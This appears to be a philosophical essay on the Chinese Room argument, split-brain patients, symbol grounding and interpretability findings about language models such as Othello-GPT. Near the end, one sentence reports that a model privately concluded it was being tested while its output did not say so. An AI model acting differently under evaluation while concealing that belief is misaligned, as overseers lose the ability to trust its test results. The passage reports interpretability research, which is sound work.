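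Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (December 2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and a fourth, B.T., whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of it at the back. They compared tasks that one hemisphere can do alone with tasks that need both. In one task, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to show where the touch was, either on the same hand or at the matching place on the other.

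| Patient | Corpus callosum left after surgery | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| N.R. | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| T.J. | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| L.J. | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| B.T. | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Guessing would be right 20 to 25 per cent of the time. T.J. said she felt nothing when an experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand perfectly well. B.T. showed no sign of disconnection in any of the tasks, which also covered vision and language.

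Bekir and colleagues think their results support the classic picture, and suggest that cues between the hemispheres may explain what Pinto and colleagues found. There were few trials, and N.R. could follow spoken commands and copy block patterns with either hand. The three patients with complete cuts had also had surgery less than three years earlier, whereas the patients in the 2017 study had had many years to adapt. Both sets of findings may therefore be correct for the patients tested.

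Neither study shows directly how many conscious subjects a patient has. The 2020 review, whose authors include both Pinto and Volz, concluded that the evidence was insufficient to settle the question. The 2025 study doesn't settle it either, because it measured which tasks patients could do. *How to Live in the Moment* also leaves open whether the findings reveal disunity in phenomenal consciousness or only in access.

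De Haan and colleagues propose a better test. Researchers could ask a patient to choose freely among four options by imagining something different for each, then use brain scans to read the choice in each hemisphere. Unrelated choices would be evidence of two minds. The closest evidence so far comes from a patient called P.S., who had unusually good language in both hemispheres. In *A divided mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) described him as the first split-brain patient who clearly had two conscious processes. When they asked what job he wanted, he said "draftsman", but his left hand spelled out "automobile race". The result is striking, but it comes from only one patient.

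### What a divided mind would mean for the argument

If the operation does produce two subjects, a believer in simple souls has to say that a second soul arrived during surgery or had been there all along, because a thing without parts can't split. Neither is impossible, but each seems designed only to save the theory. The organisational answer predicts the division directly, because the surgeon has cut the connections that made the contents of the two hemispheres jointly available.

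Suppose instead that one subject remains, as McDougall expected. This fits the simple soul better, but the patient's one soul would have both images and still be unable to tell whether they matched. Having a single subject would then not be enough to unite the components of a thought, and the simple soul was supposed to explain how they are united.

If a split-brain patient were still a single subject, that would also be awkward for the organisational answer, because information would belong to one mind without being jointly available. Supporters of recurrent processing theory, which holds that consciousness doesn't depend on attention or report, think this happens even in healthy people. When we follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks only those on the opposite side, yet we seem to experience them all at once. But a healthy person can describe both sides, so the information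 is jointly available for some purposes. This is partly true of split-brain patients too, who can report where things are on either side. Integrated information theory implies instead that split-brain surgery creates two subjects.

The organisational answer suggests that unity comes in degrees, because information can be jointly available for only some purposes. De Haan and colleagues mention philosophers who hold that a split-brain patient has two minds that share only some experiences, or even something like one and a half points of view. It is hard to imagine what that would be like, and nobody has shown that it happens. But if it is possible, Leibniz is wrong, because nothing without parts could be partly one subject and partly two.

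### "Hot" and "dog"

Split-brain research also includes a two-word version of James's example. Volz and colleagues describe a patient, J.W., who saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Each word affected what he drew, but he did not combine their meanings. People with an intact corpus callosum can do so, although the words reach different hemispheres in them too. We can explain this difference by the connection J.W. lacked, without supposing that everyone else has a thinker without parts.

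The organisational answer therefore seems sufficient for understanding a language. Someone understands a phrase as a whole only if its words jointly affect what that person infers, says and does. The Chinese room can meet this condition. To answer that the man in Schank's story did not eat his hamburger, the system has to combine the fact that the hamburger was burned with the fact that the man left angrily. Both facts help determine the answer, even though the operator can't read the story and no single book or scrap of paper need contain all of it. The symbols may still mean nothing to the system, but that would be a different defect, and the argument from unity gives no reason to expect it.

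If real understanding includes an experience of what the words mean, and that experience must have a single subject, then the argument applies to that part of understanding. But much of what we call understanding doesn't obviously require such an experience. For example, split-brain patients can match written words to pictures on their left that they can't name aloud. Researchers disagree about whether a separate consciousness accompanies this ability, but they can establish that a patient has the ability without settling that question.

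The argument from unity is therefore strongest for conscious experience, because we find the green and the smell of cabbage together in our own. But Leibniz also needs the argument to cover unconscious perceptions. His definition of perception requires a single subject, but it gives him no answer to Kant's suggestion that the unity might be collective.

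## If one person memorises the whole system, does anything understand?

A split-brain patient may be one subject or two, and Searle's main answer to the systems reply raises a similar question about a man with an intact brain. Searle supposes that the operator memorises the rules in the ledger and the data banks of Chinese symbols, and does all the calculations in his head. He can then work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

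In Block's version of the room, an operator who had memorised the system would recall book 17 instead of taking it off the shelf. He would change the marks on a pad that exists only in his memory, then remember to turn to book 193. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he could wander about conversing in Chinese without knowing the Chinese word for hamburger.

Searle hopes that having the operator memorise the whole system will close the gap that defenders of the systems reply found in his argument. The operator now works outdoors and runs the program by himself, without books, a pad or a board.

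Hofstadter guessed that the program the operator must memorise would fill millions of pages. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper objects that Searle claims to know what memorising it would be like, though nobody could do it. Damper also remembers learning multiplication tables by rote as a child, and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. But he used them to solve problems, with a teacher's help, whereas the operator's rules never tell him what any symbol stands for. Most critics therefore grant that the operator understands nothing, but question whether it follows that the system understands nothing either.

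### From the person to the part

In the original room, Searle seemed to infer that the whole doesn't understand from the fact that one part doesn't. Outdoors the operator is the whole and the system is the part, so the inference runs the other way. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, identifies the premises it needs:

1. The operator does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the operator.
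3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

Copeland accepts that this argument is valid but rejects the third premise, which he calls the Part-Of principle. Searle gives no reason for believing it.

The principle is false if we take it literally, since a man's tooth can fit inside a matchbox even though the man can't. Searle needs it only for mental abilities, but Copeland has two kinds of counterexample even there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2002 that we can catch cricket balls because modules in our brains solve tensor equations. Few cricketers could solve such an equation on paper. This example is not very strong, because a flying ball also moves as equations describe, and nobody thinks the ball solves them. Perhaps the module also only guides the hand in a way that equations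 describe, without solving them.

In Copeland's other example, fanatical researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without impairing his faculties. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and future. Wires connect this area to a keyboard and a screen, where the man watches formulas that mean nothing to him. A part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

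Searle might insist that the man can now prove theorems, since part of him can. But then the man's sincere denial would be no evidence that he can't. The operator's denial that he understands Chinese would also be no evidence, and Searle's argument depends on accepting that denial.

Damper calls a similar story of Copeland's "wildly imaginative and totally implausible". That seems a weak objection to a counterexample, since the Part-Of principle is supposed to hold in imaginary cases too. A man who memorises millions of pages is also hardly more plausible. A more serious objection is that Searle could accept the story and say that the patch of cortex produces proofs without understanding them, as a pocket calculator produces sums.

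A case that uses only living brains avoids this. Suppose surgeons kept a Chinese speaker's brain alive in the operator's abdomen, fed by his blood, and connected it to a keyboard and screen. Searle thinks brains understand, so he should agree that this one understands Chinese although the operator doesn't. He could reply that the brain isn't really part of the operator, because it is somebody else's. But then being inside the operator is not enough to make something part of him in the relevant sense, and Searle would have to show that the memorised system is part of him in that sense.

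### What the Chinese subsystem knows

Searle considered the suggestion that the operator contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they "are not even remotely alike". He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers and that the questions are about a restaurant, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

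This is a good description of what the operator knows about the Chinese symbols. Searle also applies it to the Chinese subsystem, but his opponents dispute that it fits the subsystem. He complains that they insist without argument that the subsystem understands, yet he seems to deny it here without giving an argument either.

If one person memorises the whole system, it is hard to see whom we could ask whether anything understands Chinese. zinbiel imagines a room with one slot for Chinese and another for English. Someone posts the English question "Do you know what we've been discussing?" and the operator, using his own brain, writes back that he has no idea. The same question in Chinese goes through the program, and the answer is "Of course I know". The Chinese answer proves nothing, because Searle and his critics agreed at the outset not to take the program's answers at face value. But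 the English answer is evidence only about what the operator himself understands, and this remains true when he memorises the program and no longer needs the slots.

Searle also says that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that manipulates meaningless symbols by following English rules. The Chinese subsystem does depend on the English one, since the Chinese conversation would stop if the operator forgot his English. But one thinker can depend on others without sharing their thoughts. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole, who later wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese Room, imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that squirting chemicals at their neighbours could produce a speaker of English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, that would not show that Cole didn't understand English.

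Searle's remaining argument is that the systems reply would count far too many things as understanding. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, so he asks why it shouldn't count as an understanding subsystem too. This would be a serious problem for anyone who thought that every program produces understanding. Defenders of the reply claim only that the right program does, and a stomach doesn't seem to be running one that could discuss restaurants. Searle answers that outsiders could treat food as information. They could, but they would have trouble finding a single interpretation of the stomach's output that gave sensible answers to a series of new questions.

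The subsystems do seem to differ in one real way. The operator has seen and eaten hamburgers, which connects the English word to them, but nothing similar connects the Chinese symbols to hamburgers. If symbols need such a connection to have meaning, the Chinese subsystem lacks something important. But the symbols in the original room lacked it too, so memorising the system does not strengthen this objection.

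### Two minds in one body

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* presents Block's answer alongside Searle's own words. Block says the library and the scratch pad are harder to see once the operator has memorised them, "but they are not gone". The operator used to copy a symbol from one piece of paper to another, and now he copies it from one remembered piece of paper to another. He does the work of the CPU and simulates the other components as well. If the room's organisation was enough for understanding, the same organisation should be enough inside his head.

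On this view, the operator's body contains two intelligent systems, and the English-speaking one runs the Chinese-speaking one. The operator is aware of his own thoughts, such as which instruction comes next, but not of the Chinese system's thoughts, which he implements. Dennett similarly suggested in 1980, as Damper quotes him, that there are either two people in one body or one English speaker "engulfed within another person" who understands Chinese.

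Block imagines the work as a job. The operator arrives on Monday morning and follows the program until five. He concentrates so hard on the instructions that he doesn't try to guess what anyone is saying. If someone speaks to him in English, he gives whatever response the program dictates, perhaps a badly pronounced "No speak English" that the simulated Chinese speaker once memorised. He may not even recognise it as English. After work, he reacts to Chinese as any other monolingual English speaker would.

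Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, finds this unpersuasive. Plenty of bilingual people speak only one of their languages at work, and we don't conclude that each of them is two people. The operator must also understand English while he works, because the rules he follows are in English. Block can accept this, since on his account the English speaker is there all day. Bilingual people also differ from the operator in that they can say in one language what they have just heard in the other.

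Restrepo has a better objection to Block's comparison with multiple personality, in which one personality is often unaware of another. If both personalities belong to one person, that person understands Chinese through one of them. If they are two people, and the second takes over during working hours, the second person is running the program and the operator isn't. The comparison does seem poor, because in multiple personality one personality usually takes over from another, and neither produces the other by following rules. Block needs both to be present at once, with one producing the other.

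Restrepo argues more generally that the operator is the computer, so his understanding is what matters. When Alan Turing laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, "computer" was still a job title for a person who calculated by rote, and Turing modelled his machines on such people. On Copeland's own account, to compute is to carry out an algorithm, and the operator does that. Restrepo also thinks that comparisons with companies support Searle. If a company's only member sells nuclear material to North Korea, we hold that person responsible.

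But even a one-person company can differ from its owner. It can be bankrupt when the owner is rich, or owe a debt that the owner does not. We therefore can't assume that whatever is true of the operator is true of everything he brings about, even when he does all the work. Restrepo's argument about computers is harder to answer, because Searle defined strong AI as the view that the programmed computer "really is a mind". If the operator is the computer and he understands no Chinese, strong AI in that form is false. (Restrepo himself would save it by arguing that the operator does understand.)

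### Implementing a mind and having one

Haugeland denies that the operator's ignorance is relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that Searle has changed the question to what it would be like to consciously implement another mind within his own. The theory doesn't imply that someone who implements a mind would have that mind's thoughts. It also doesn't imply that ordinary English speakers consciously follow a program, so the operator's experience of following one doesn't show what understanding would be like if the theory were true.

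The *virtual mind reply* develops this by claiming that the running program creates a new mind, which understands Chinese and is neither the operator nor the whole system. Marvin Minsky suggested something similar when Searle's article first appeared. He thought that if one part of a mind merely did the housekeeping for another, each part would have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales.

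Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, whom the encyclopedia also credits with an early version, agreed that nothing understands in Searle's example as he describes it, because the symbols have no connection with anyone's beliefs, motives or decisions. If somebody told the operator in Chinese that his house was on fire, he wouldn't run home. But they thought the missing connections were computational, so a much richer program could supply them.

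Software provides a model for how one mind might run another. A modern laptop can imitate a 1980s home computer closely enough to run its old programs. Programmers call the imitated machine virtual, but it really does calculate. It has 64 kilobytes of memory and can run out while the laptop still has plenty, even though both machines run on the same chips.

The encyclopedia also uses the example of a video game character, which is virtual too, but this example helps the reply less. A dragon in a game doesn't burn anything, and a character who supposedly speaks Chinese may likewise understand nothing. The imitated computer is real because imitating a calculation correctly is a way of calculating. Searle and his critics disagree about whether imitating a Chinese speaker is also a way of understanding Chinese, so the model shows only that two sets of properties can exist in one machine.

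Searle's argument doesn't exclude the possibility that the person who memorises the system has a second mind. In a 1989 paper about an imaginary computer built from buckets of water, the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", even though Maudlin's own main target was computational theories of consciousness. David Chalmers similarly regards the operator as a mere causal facilitator, and suggests that two mental systems might occupy the same physical space.

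Defenders of the systems reply change the claim that Searle set out to refute by giving up the idea that the computer itself understands and saying instead that running the program creates something that does. This is a real concession, but the revised claim is just as ambitious, because if it is true, programming a computer would be enough to create a mind.

### Cole's two languages

Cole's first argument for the virtual mind reply is that Searle says too little about the conversation. Unlike Schank's programs, a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would not describe Searle, the operator, and his height, breakfast and politics would have no influence on them. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other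 than Searle.

His second argument, from 1991, is meant to show that this someone isn't the system either. He imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Suppose the Chinese answers are those of a woman from Chengdu who admires Mao and says she knows no Korean. The Korean answers are those of a man from Busan who despises Mao and says he knows no Chinese. The argument then runs:

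1. If running the program creates understanding, someone understands the Chinese questions and someone understands the Korean ones.
2. Whoever understands the Chinese questions knows no Korean, and whoever understands the Korean questions knows no Chinese.
3. Nobody can both know Korean and not know it, so these are two different minds.
4. The system is only one thing, so it can't be identical with both minds, and it has no better claim to be one of them than the other.
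5. So neither mind is the system.

The third step uses Leibniz's law, the principle that if two things are one and the same, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The operator knows neither language, so he can't be either mind.

The second step is open to doubt. A novelist who knows Chinese and Korean could write letters in the names of a Chinese-speaking character and a Korean-speaking one, each denying any knowledge of the other's language. One mind would be behind all the letters, so what the characters say about themselves is not enough to show that there are two minds. Cole's case is stronger if the program keeps the two stores of knowledge apart, so that nothing said in Chinese ever affects an answer in Korean. The novelist has no such barrier, and if the program has none either, we might reasonably suspect that a single system understands both languages and pretends not to.

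Even with the barrier, a defender of the systems reply doesn't have to accept Cole's conclusion that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them. Perhaps one subsystem understands Chinese and another understands Korean, and the operator is part of both. The argument shows that we shouldn't credit the whole system with understanding, but a suitable part of it might still understand.

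On either account, different minds could depend on the same matter and be distinguished by the pattern in which it works. This is far from the view of Leibniz, who would presumably have considered a virtual mind even less real than a flock of sheep.

### Harnad, Penrose and Kaernbach's experiment

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks the outdoor version of Searle's argument decisively defeats the systems reply. Damper quotes his complaint that the reply's defenders, having lost the argument about the room, resort to an "even more ad hoc counter-argument" about a second system inside Searle. Harnad is partly right, since nobody who met a man reciting memorised rules would suspect that he contained a second mind unless a theory required it. But functionalists already held that the right organisation is enough for understanding, wherever it occurs, so they did not invent the second mind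 just to answer Searle. Harnad also concedes that such speculations show the argument "is not a proof", and Searle needs a proof to rule out every possible program.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds the virtual mind implausible. He expands the room to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and doubts that a "disembodied 'understanding'" could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own consciousness at all. But the reply predicts that the person would be unaffected, just as each of Cole's conscious neurons would notice nothing. "Disembodied" is also unfair, because the second mind would depend on the operator's brain as much as the first does. Penrose is right that the idea is very hard to believe, which is a reason to demand good evidence for it but doesn't show that it is false.

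Christian Kaernbach tried to test this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small number system with its own addition and multiplication. In the field with five elements, for example, the numbers start again after 4, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. With A for 0, B for 1 and so on, the same sum would be D + E = C. The participants first worked from a table of rules and eventually knew it by heart, much as Searle's operator does.

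Participants who had not been told what the letters meant mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of the meaning. To look for hidden understanding, Kaernbach compared the time they took on different problems with that of a control group who had been told. The two patterns were quite similar, but he attributed this to memory load and to priming, in which one response speeds up another. He found no sign that the uninformed group tacitly knew what the letters meant.

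The first result supports Searle's claim that people can follow rules for symbols without learning what the symbols mean, which most of his critics already grant. The second has little bearing on the virtual mind reply. Its defenders think that a program capable of a full conversation might create a mind, and a small table of sums can't hold a conversation. Kaernbach also looked for tacit knowledge in the participants, but according to the reply, the knowledge would belong to someone else. If he had found it, the best explanation would probably have been that the participants had partly worked out the meaning themselves.

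### A disproof withdrawn

These replies do not show that the memorised system understands Chinese. Copeland says he is criticising an inference, and he agrees with Searle that Schank's program understood nothing. Block's conclusion about the operator's body depends on whether the systems reply was right about the room. Cole addresses who would understand if anyone did. A sceptic could accept all of these arguments and still believe that the operator is the only mind present.

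But Searle can no longer base that belief on the operator's ignorance. He would need a separate reason to think that the memorised symbols mean nothing to the Chinese subsystem. Any such reason should apply just as well to the original room or to an ordinary computer, so his argument wouldn't need anyone to memorise the system.

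## Can relations among symbols give them meaning?

In 1982, Searle told Dennett in The New York Review of Books that the real issue between them was how a system of any size could attach meaning to its symbols. He wrote that no defender of the systems reply had "even begun to show how it could".

The word "attach" may make the task look harder than it is, because it suggests that someone has the symbols and the meanings separately and then joins them, as a logician does with an artificial language. But a photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it takes it for someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to distinguish what a thing is about from what people interpret it as being about. Dennett complained in 1987 that Searle had confused the claim that meaning cannot come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of meaning cannot.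 If Dennett is right, a system's symbols could have meanings that nothing in the system is aware of.

Philosophers have two main accounts of how a symbol could get a meaning without anyone assigning it one. In one, the meaning comes from the symbol's relations with other symbols in the same system, and in the other, it comes from the symbol's causal links with the things it stands for.

### Meaning from inference

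Anyone who knows the word "kiwi" can infer from "this is a kiwi" that the thing is a bird and cannot fly. According to *inferential role semantics*, connections like these give the word its meaning. The encyclopedia describes a computer whose state for kiwis is linked to its states for "bird" and "flightless". The "flightless" state in turn gets its content from links to "not" and to a state for moving through the air under one's own power. Together, such links form "a kind of mental dictionary". The links are causal, so when the machine enters the kiwi state, it tends to enter the bird state too, without anyone having to interpret the states.

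This account suits the systems reply, since the relations hold among all the symbols in the room and the operator handles only a few at a time. Schank expressed a similar idea in 1978, when he wrote that by "understand" he meant that his program could build a linked chain of concepts representing what happened in a story. He later changed his mind, and by 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". The philosopher William Rapaport has long argued that understanding is a special form of syntax, in which words are linked to concepts that are themselves symbols.

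The main difficulty is that one network of inferences can fit several subjects. Suppose a program has the symbols P, Q and R, and these rules:

1. Every P is a Q.
2. Most Qs are R.
3. No P is R.

We could read P as "kiwi", Q as "bird" and R as "able to fly", or equally as "whale", "mammal" and "living on land". All three rules are true either way, and nothing in the program makes the first reading the correct one. Adding rules narrows the choice. A rule that every P lays eggs would exclude whales but not penguins. A rule that every P lives in New Zealand would narrow it further, but "New Zealand" would be one more symbol in need of a meaning.

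Even a complete network of relations among symbols leaves what they refer to partly indeterminate. If "Paris" named London, "London" named Paris, and "is in France" applied to whatever would be in France if the two cities changed places, "Paris is in France" would still be true. If every other predicate were adjusted in the same way, every other sentence would also keep its truth value. Jerome Wakefield argued in 2003 that indeterminacy is a serious problem for computational accounts of meaning.

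Searle said that the room's symbols could just as well be chess moves or stock market predictions. McCarthy drew on code-breaking to answer this kind of claim. If we matched the Chinese characters in their standard order with English words in alphabetical order, the conversation would turn into gibberish that follows no rules anyone could state briefly. Code-breakers depend on wrong solutions producing gibberish. McCarthy said that if each letter of a message stands for some other letter, about twenty letters are enough for only one solution to make sense. The code-breaker can then check that solution by using it to decode further messages.

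This seems a good answer to the stock market example. Someone at the window might read the first slip as a forecast, but would soon meet slips that make no sense as forecasts. It also counts somewhat against the exchange of Paris and London, which needs more complicated predicates than the ordinary reading. But a code-breaker who solves a German cipher recognises the solution because it is in German, and the room has no second language to decode into. McCarthy's argument shows that the structure of the symbols greatly restricts what they could mean, but not that they mean anything to the system. McCarthy also compared code-breaking with learning a language without a teacher or a dictionary, but there he relied on people's behaviour as well as their words, and behaviour is outside the network.

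Some symbols in a computer may get a simpler kind of meaning from what they make the machine do. Boden argued that because programs have effects, they have "a toehold in semantics". For example, an instruction that turns part of a screen red plausibly means something like "make this red". This doesn't explain how "hamburger" could have meaning, because it is not an instruction and a computer in a room never does anything with hamburgers.

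### Cameras, wheels and a ticker tape

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one. The *robot reply* is therefore to give the computer a body, with cameras and microphones to sense its surroundings and wheels and arms to act on them, so that it could learn as a child does. On this account, roughly, one of the robot's states stands for kiwis because kiwis cause it and the robot uses it to deal with them. This rules out the whales. It also rules out swapping Paris and London, provided that what the robot says about Paris depends on Paris.

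Searle answered by changing the room again, adding a ticker tape that prints digits. The rule book tells the operator how to use them along with the Chinese characters. The digits come from a video camera, but the operator doesn't know this. He still doesn't learn what any character means, and he has more work to do. Müller, in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, summarizes Searle's answer as the claim that sense organs supply "just more Chinese".

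The example is convincing about the operator, but the robot's defenders need not claim that he understands anything. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) observes that Searle answers every objection by arguing that it provides only "more of the same". Here his answer has the same weakness as the original argument, because the operator would see only digits whether or not the whole robot saw hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the operator would not be guilty of murder if the robot smashed much of Tokyo while he followed his rules.

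In a different objection in 1980, Fodor argued that Searle shows at most that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between its symbols and the world, not that every link would be wrong. This is fair, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were right. In 1991 he went further, claiming that a set-up with a man in the middle does not run the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he had received. Fodor's argument seems poor, since Turing had written a chess program for a person to carry out by hand.

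Crane, quoted in the encyclopedia, accepts the robot reply's point that symbols might begin to have meaning once the outside world affects the room, but he adds that this "concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation". If he is right, strong AI as Searle defined it in 1980 is false, because the same program could run with no links to the world. One could still claim that a computer with the right program and the right links could understand Chinese. Searle denied this too, but his ticker tape example doesn't refute it.

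### A dictionary with no way in

Stevan Harnad, who had defended Searle against the systems reply, turned the difficulty into a research problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up an unfamiliar word, finds only other unfamiliar words, looks those up, and never arrives at a meaning. Harnad thought that a computer's symbols are in the same position if they are defined only by other symbols. We may be able to interpret them, but he called this interpretation "parasitic" on the meanings they have for us, in a passage quoted in *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024). He called the task of giving symbols a meaning of their own the *symbol grounding problem*.

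*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Searle's criticism covers every approach to artificial intelligence, including artificial neural networks, while Harnad's problem, which he expected someone to solve, covers only systems built on symbols. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes the two kinds of non-symbolic representation that Harnad thought meaning required. One resembles the way things appear to the senses, and the other picks out the features that members of a category share. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes in this way can then learn what a zebra is from a definition.

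*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies this idea to real dictionaries, treating each one as a network of words that define other words. Nobody could learn a whole dictionary from itself, because some of its definitions are circular. For example, it might define "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large". But someone who already knew a suitable smaller set of words could learn all the others from definitions alone. Inferential relations among symbols might therefore supply most of a language's meaning, as long as some of the symbols have causal links to the world.

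Sensors don't guarantee such links. Nunes and Antunes discuss Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could perceive its surroundings, interpret sentences and carry out plans. Its programmers had decided what each symbol corresponded to, so they conclude that the meanings came from the programmers. They require a machine to learn these connections through its own experience. The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly held that a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning produced it. On his view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a living person, the copy would have no beliefs. Most machines would have none either, but a machine that learned might.

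Harnad later decided that grounding was not enough either, arguing in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding. An account of what symbols are about has to explain that feeling only if meaning depends on consciousness, which Searle believed and Dennett denied.

### Language models

Large language models make these questions practical because they learn from text rather than following conversation rules written by a programmer. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the training process adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve its predictions. A model trained only on text seems to be in the position of Harnad's learner, but with a vast library instead of one dictionary.

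*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that words are symbols for something else, so text is ungrounded for the same reason as the characters in Searle's room. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that large language models do have semantics. One of his reasons is that neural networks now recognise images and generate text in ways that Searle thought depended on the biology of the brain. This counts against some of what Searle said about brains, but not against the Chinese Room, where he granted from the start that a program might answer as well as a native speaker.

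Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT said in 2024 that it understood English words, but then agreed that Searle's argument applied to systems like itself and said that it didn't truly understand meaning. Its training text presumably contained both opinions.

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look instead at a model's internal activity, and change it to see what happens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring many of their findings together. They start from the view that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

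- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things as the facts connect them, and can keep up with changes.
- Principled understanding finds a rule that unifies many facts.

Their main example of the conceptual level is a *feature*, an internal pattern that the model uses to tell inputs apart. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in various languages, and it was strongest only when the bridge was the subject. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore helps to produce what the model writes about the bridge, rather than merely accompanying it.

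Beckmann and Queloz also describe how one feature activates others. The bridge feature, for example, might activate one for being in San Francisco. They compare these links to the ones a person must grasp between "bachelor", "man" and "unmarried". This is close to what inferential role semantics requires, but here researchers can test the links rather than just assume they exist.

### An Othello board inside a network

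The experiment that best shows a model drawing an inference uses the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Because discs change colour, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

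In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without access to a board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz report that it learned to produce legal moves reliably. It did so even in games that began with one particular opening, although Li and colleagues had removed all such games, about a quarter of the possibilities, from the training data. It therefore could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

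Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small separate programs that predict from the model's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. Simple probes made many mistakes, but more complex ones had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. Because only the complex probes were accurate, it remained unclear what the model itself represented. Beckmann and Queloz compare the case to a climate simulation. A sophisticated enough program might find jet streams in the simulation's numbers, but nobody would say the simulation understands jet streams.

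Nanda and colleagues weakened the doubt. They used simple probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white, and recovered the whole board almost perfectly. The model had kept this information in a plain form that suits the game, since whether a move is legal depends on whose turn it is.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Both teams therefore altered the model's internal board without changing the list of moves. Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc, and Nanda and colleagues erased one. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

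This lets us trace a short inference. In one position, the model's first choice was C7, which was legal because it trapped a white disc on D6. Li and colleagues measured how much the choice depended on the model's internal record of each square, and only D6 mattered much. The model thus went from the list of moves to a record of the board, and from that record to a legal move. In another version, trained on games between expert players, distant squares such as C2 also affected the choice, though not its legality. Good players similarly pay attention to the whole board.

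The model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts work when few squares are empty. The results are also limited because Othello is a tiny, closed world. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal boards in larger and more recent models, but a model that can track 64 squares may still be unable to follow a conversation about someone's divorce.

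Nobody has explained a whole commercial model in this way. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to, but it has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and proposes the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of connections.

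Translating a model's activity into words has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in English and another to reconstruct the state from the description. This is a little like McCarthy's code-breaking, because an arbitrary description would be useless to the second copy. The comparison is imperfect because the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training, and some revealed that a model had concluded it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this.

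### What the internal board is about

A defender of the systems reply should expect results like these. The network in Othello-GPT keeps track of the game, though no single connection does. The results also count against describing such a system the way Searle described the Chinese subsystem, as knowing only which squiggle follows which. But Searle could accept all of them and call the internal board more syntax. On his view, the network contains only numbers, and only the researchers know that the numbers concern discs.

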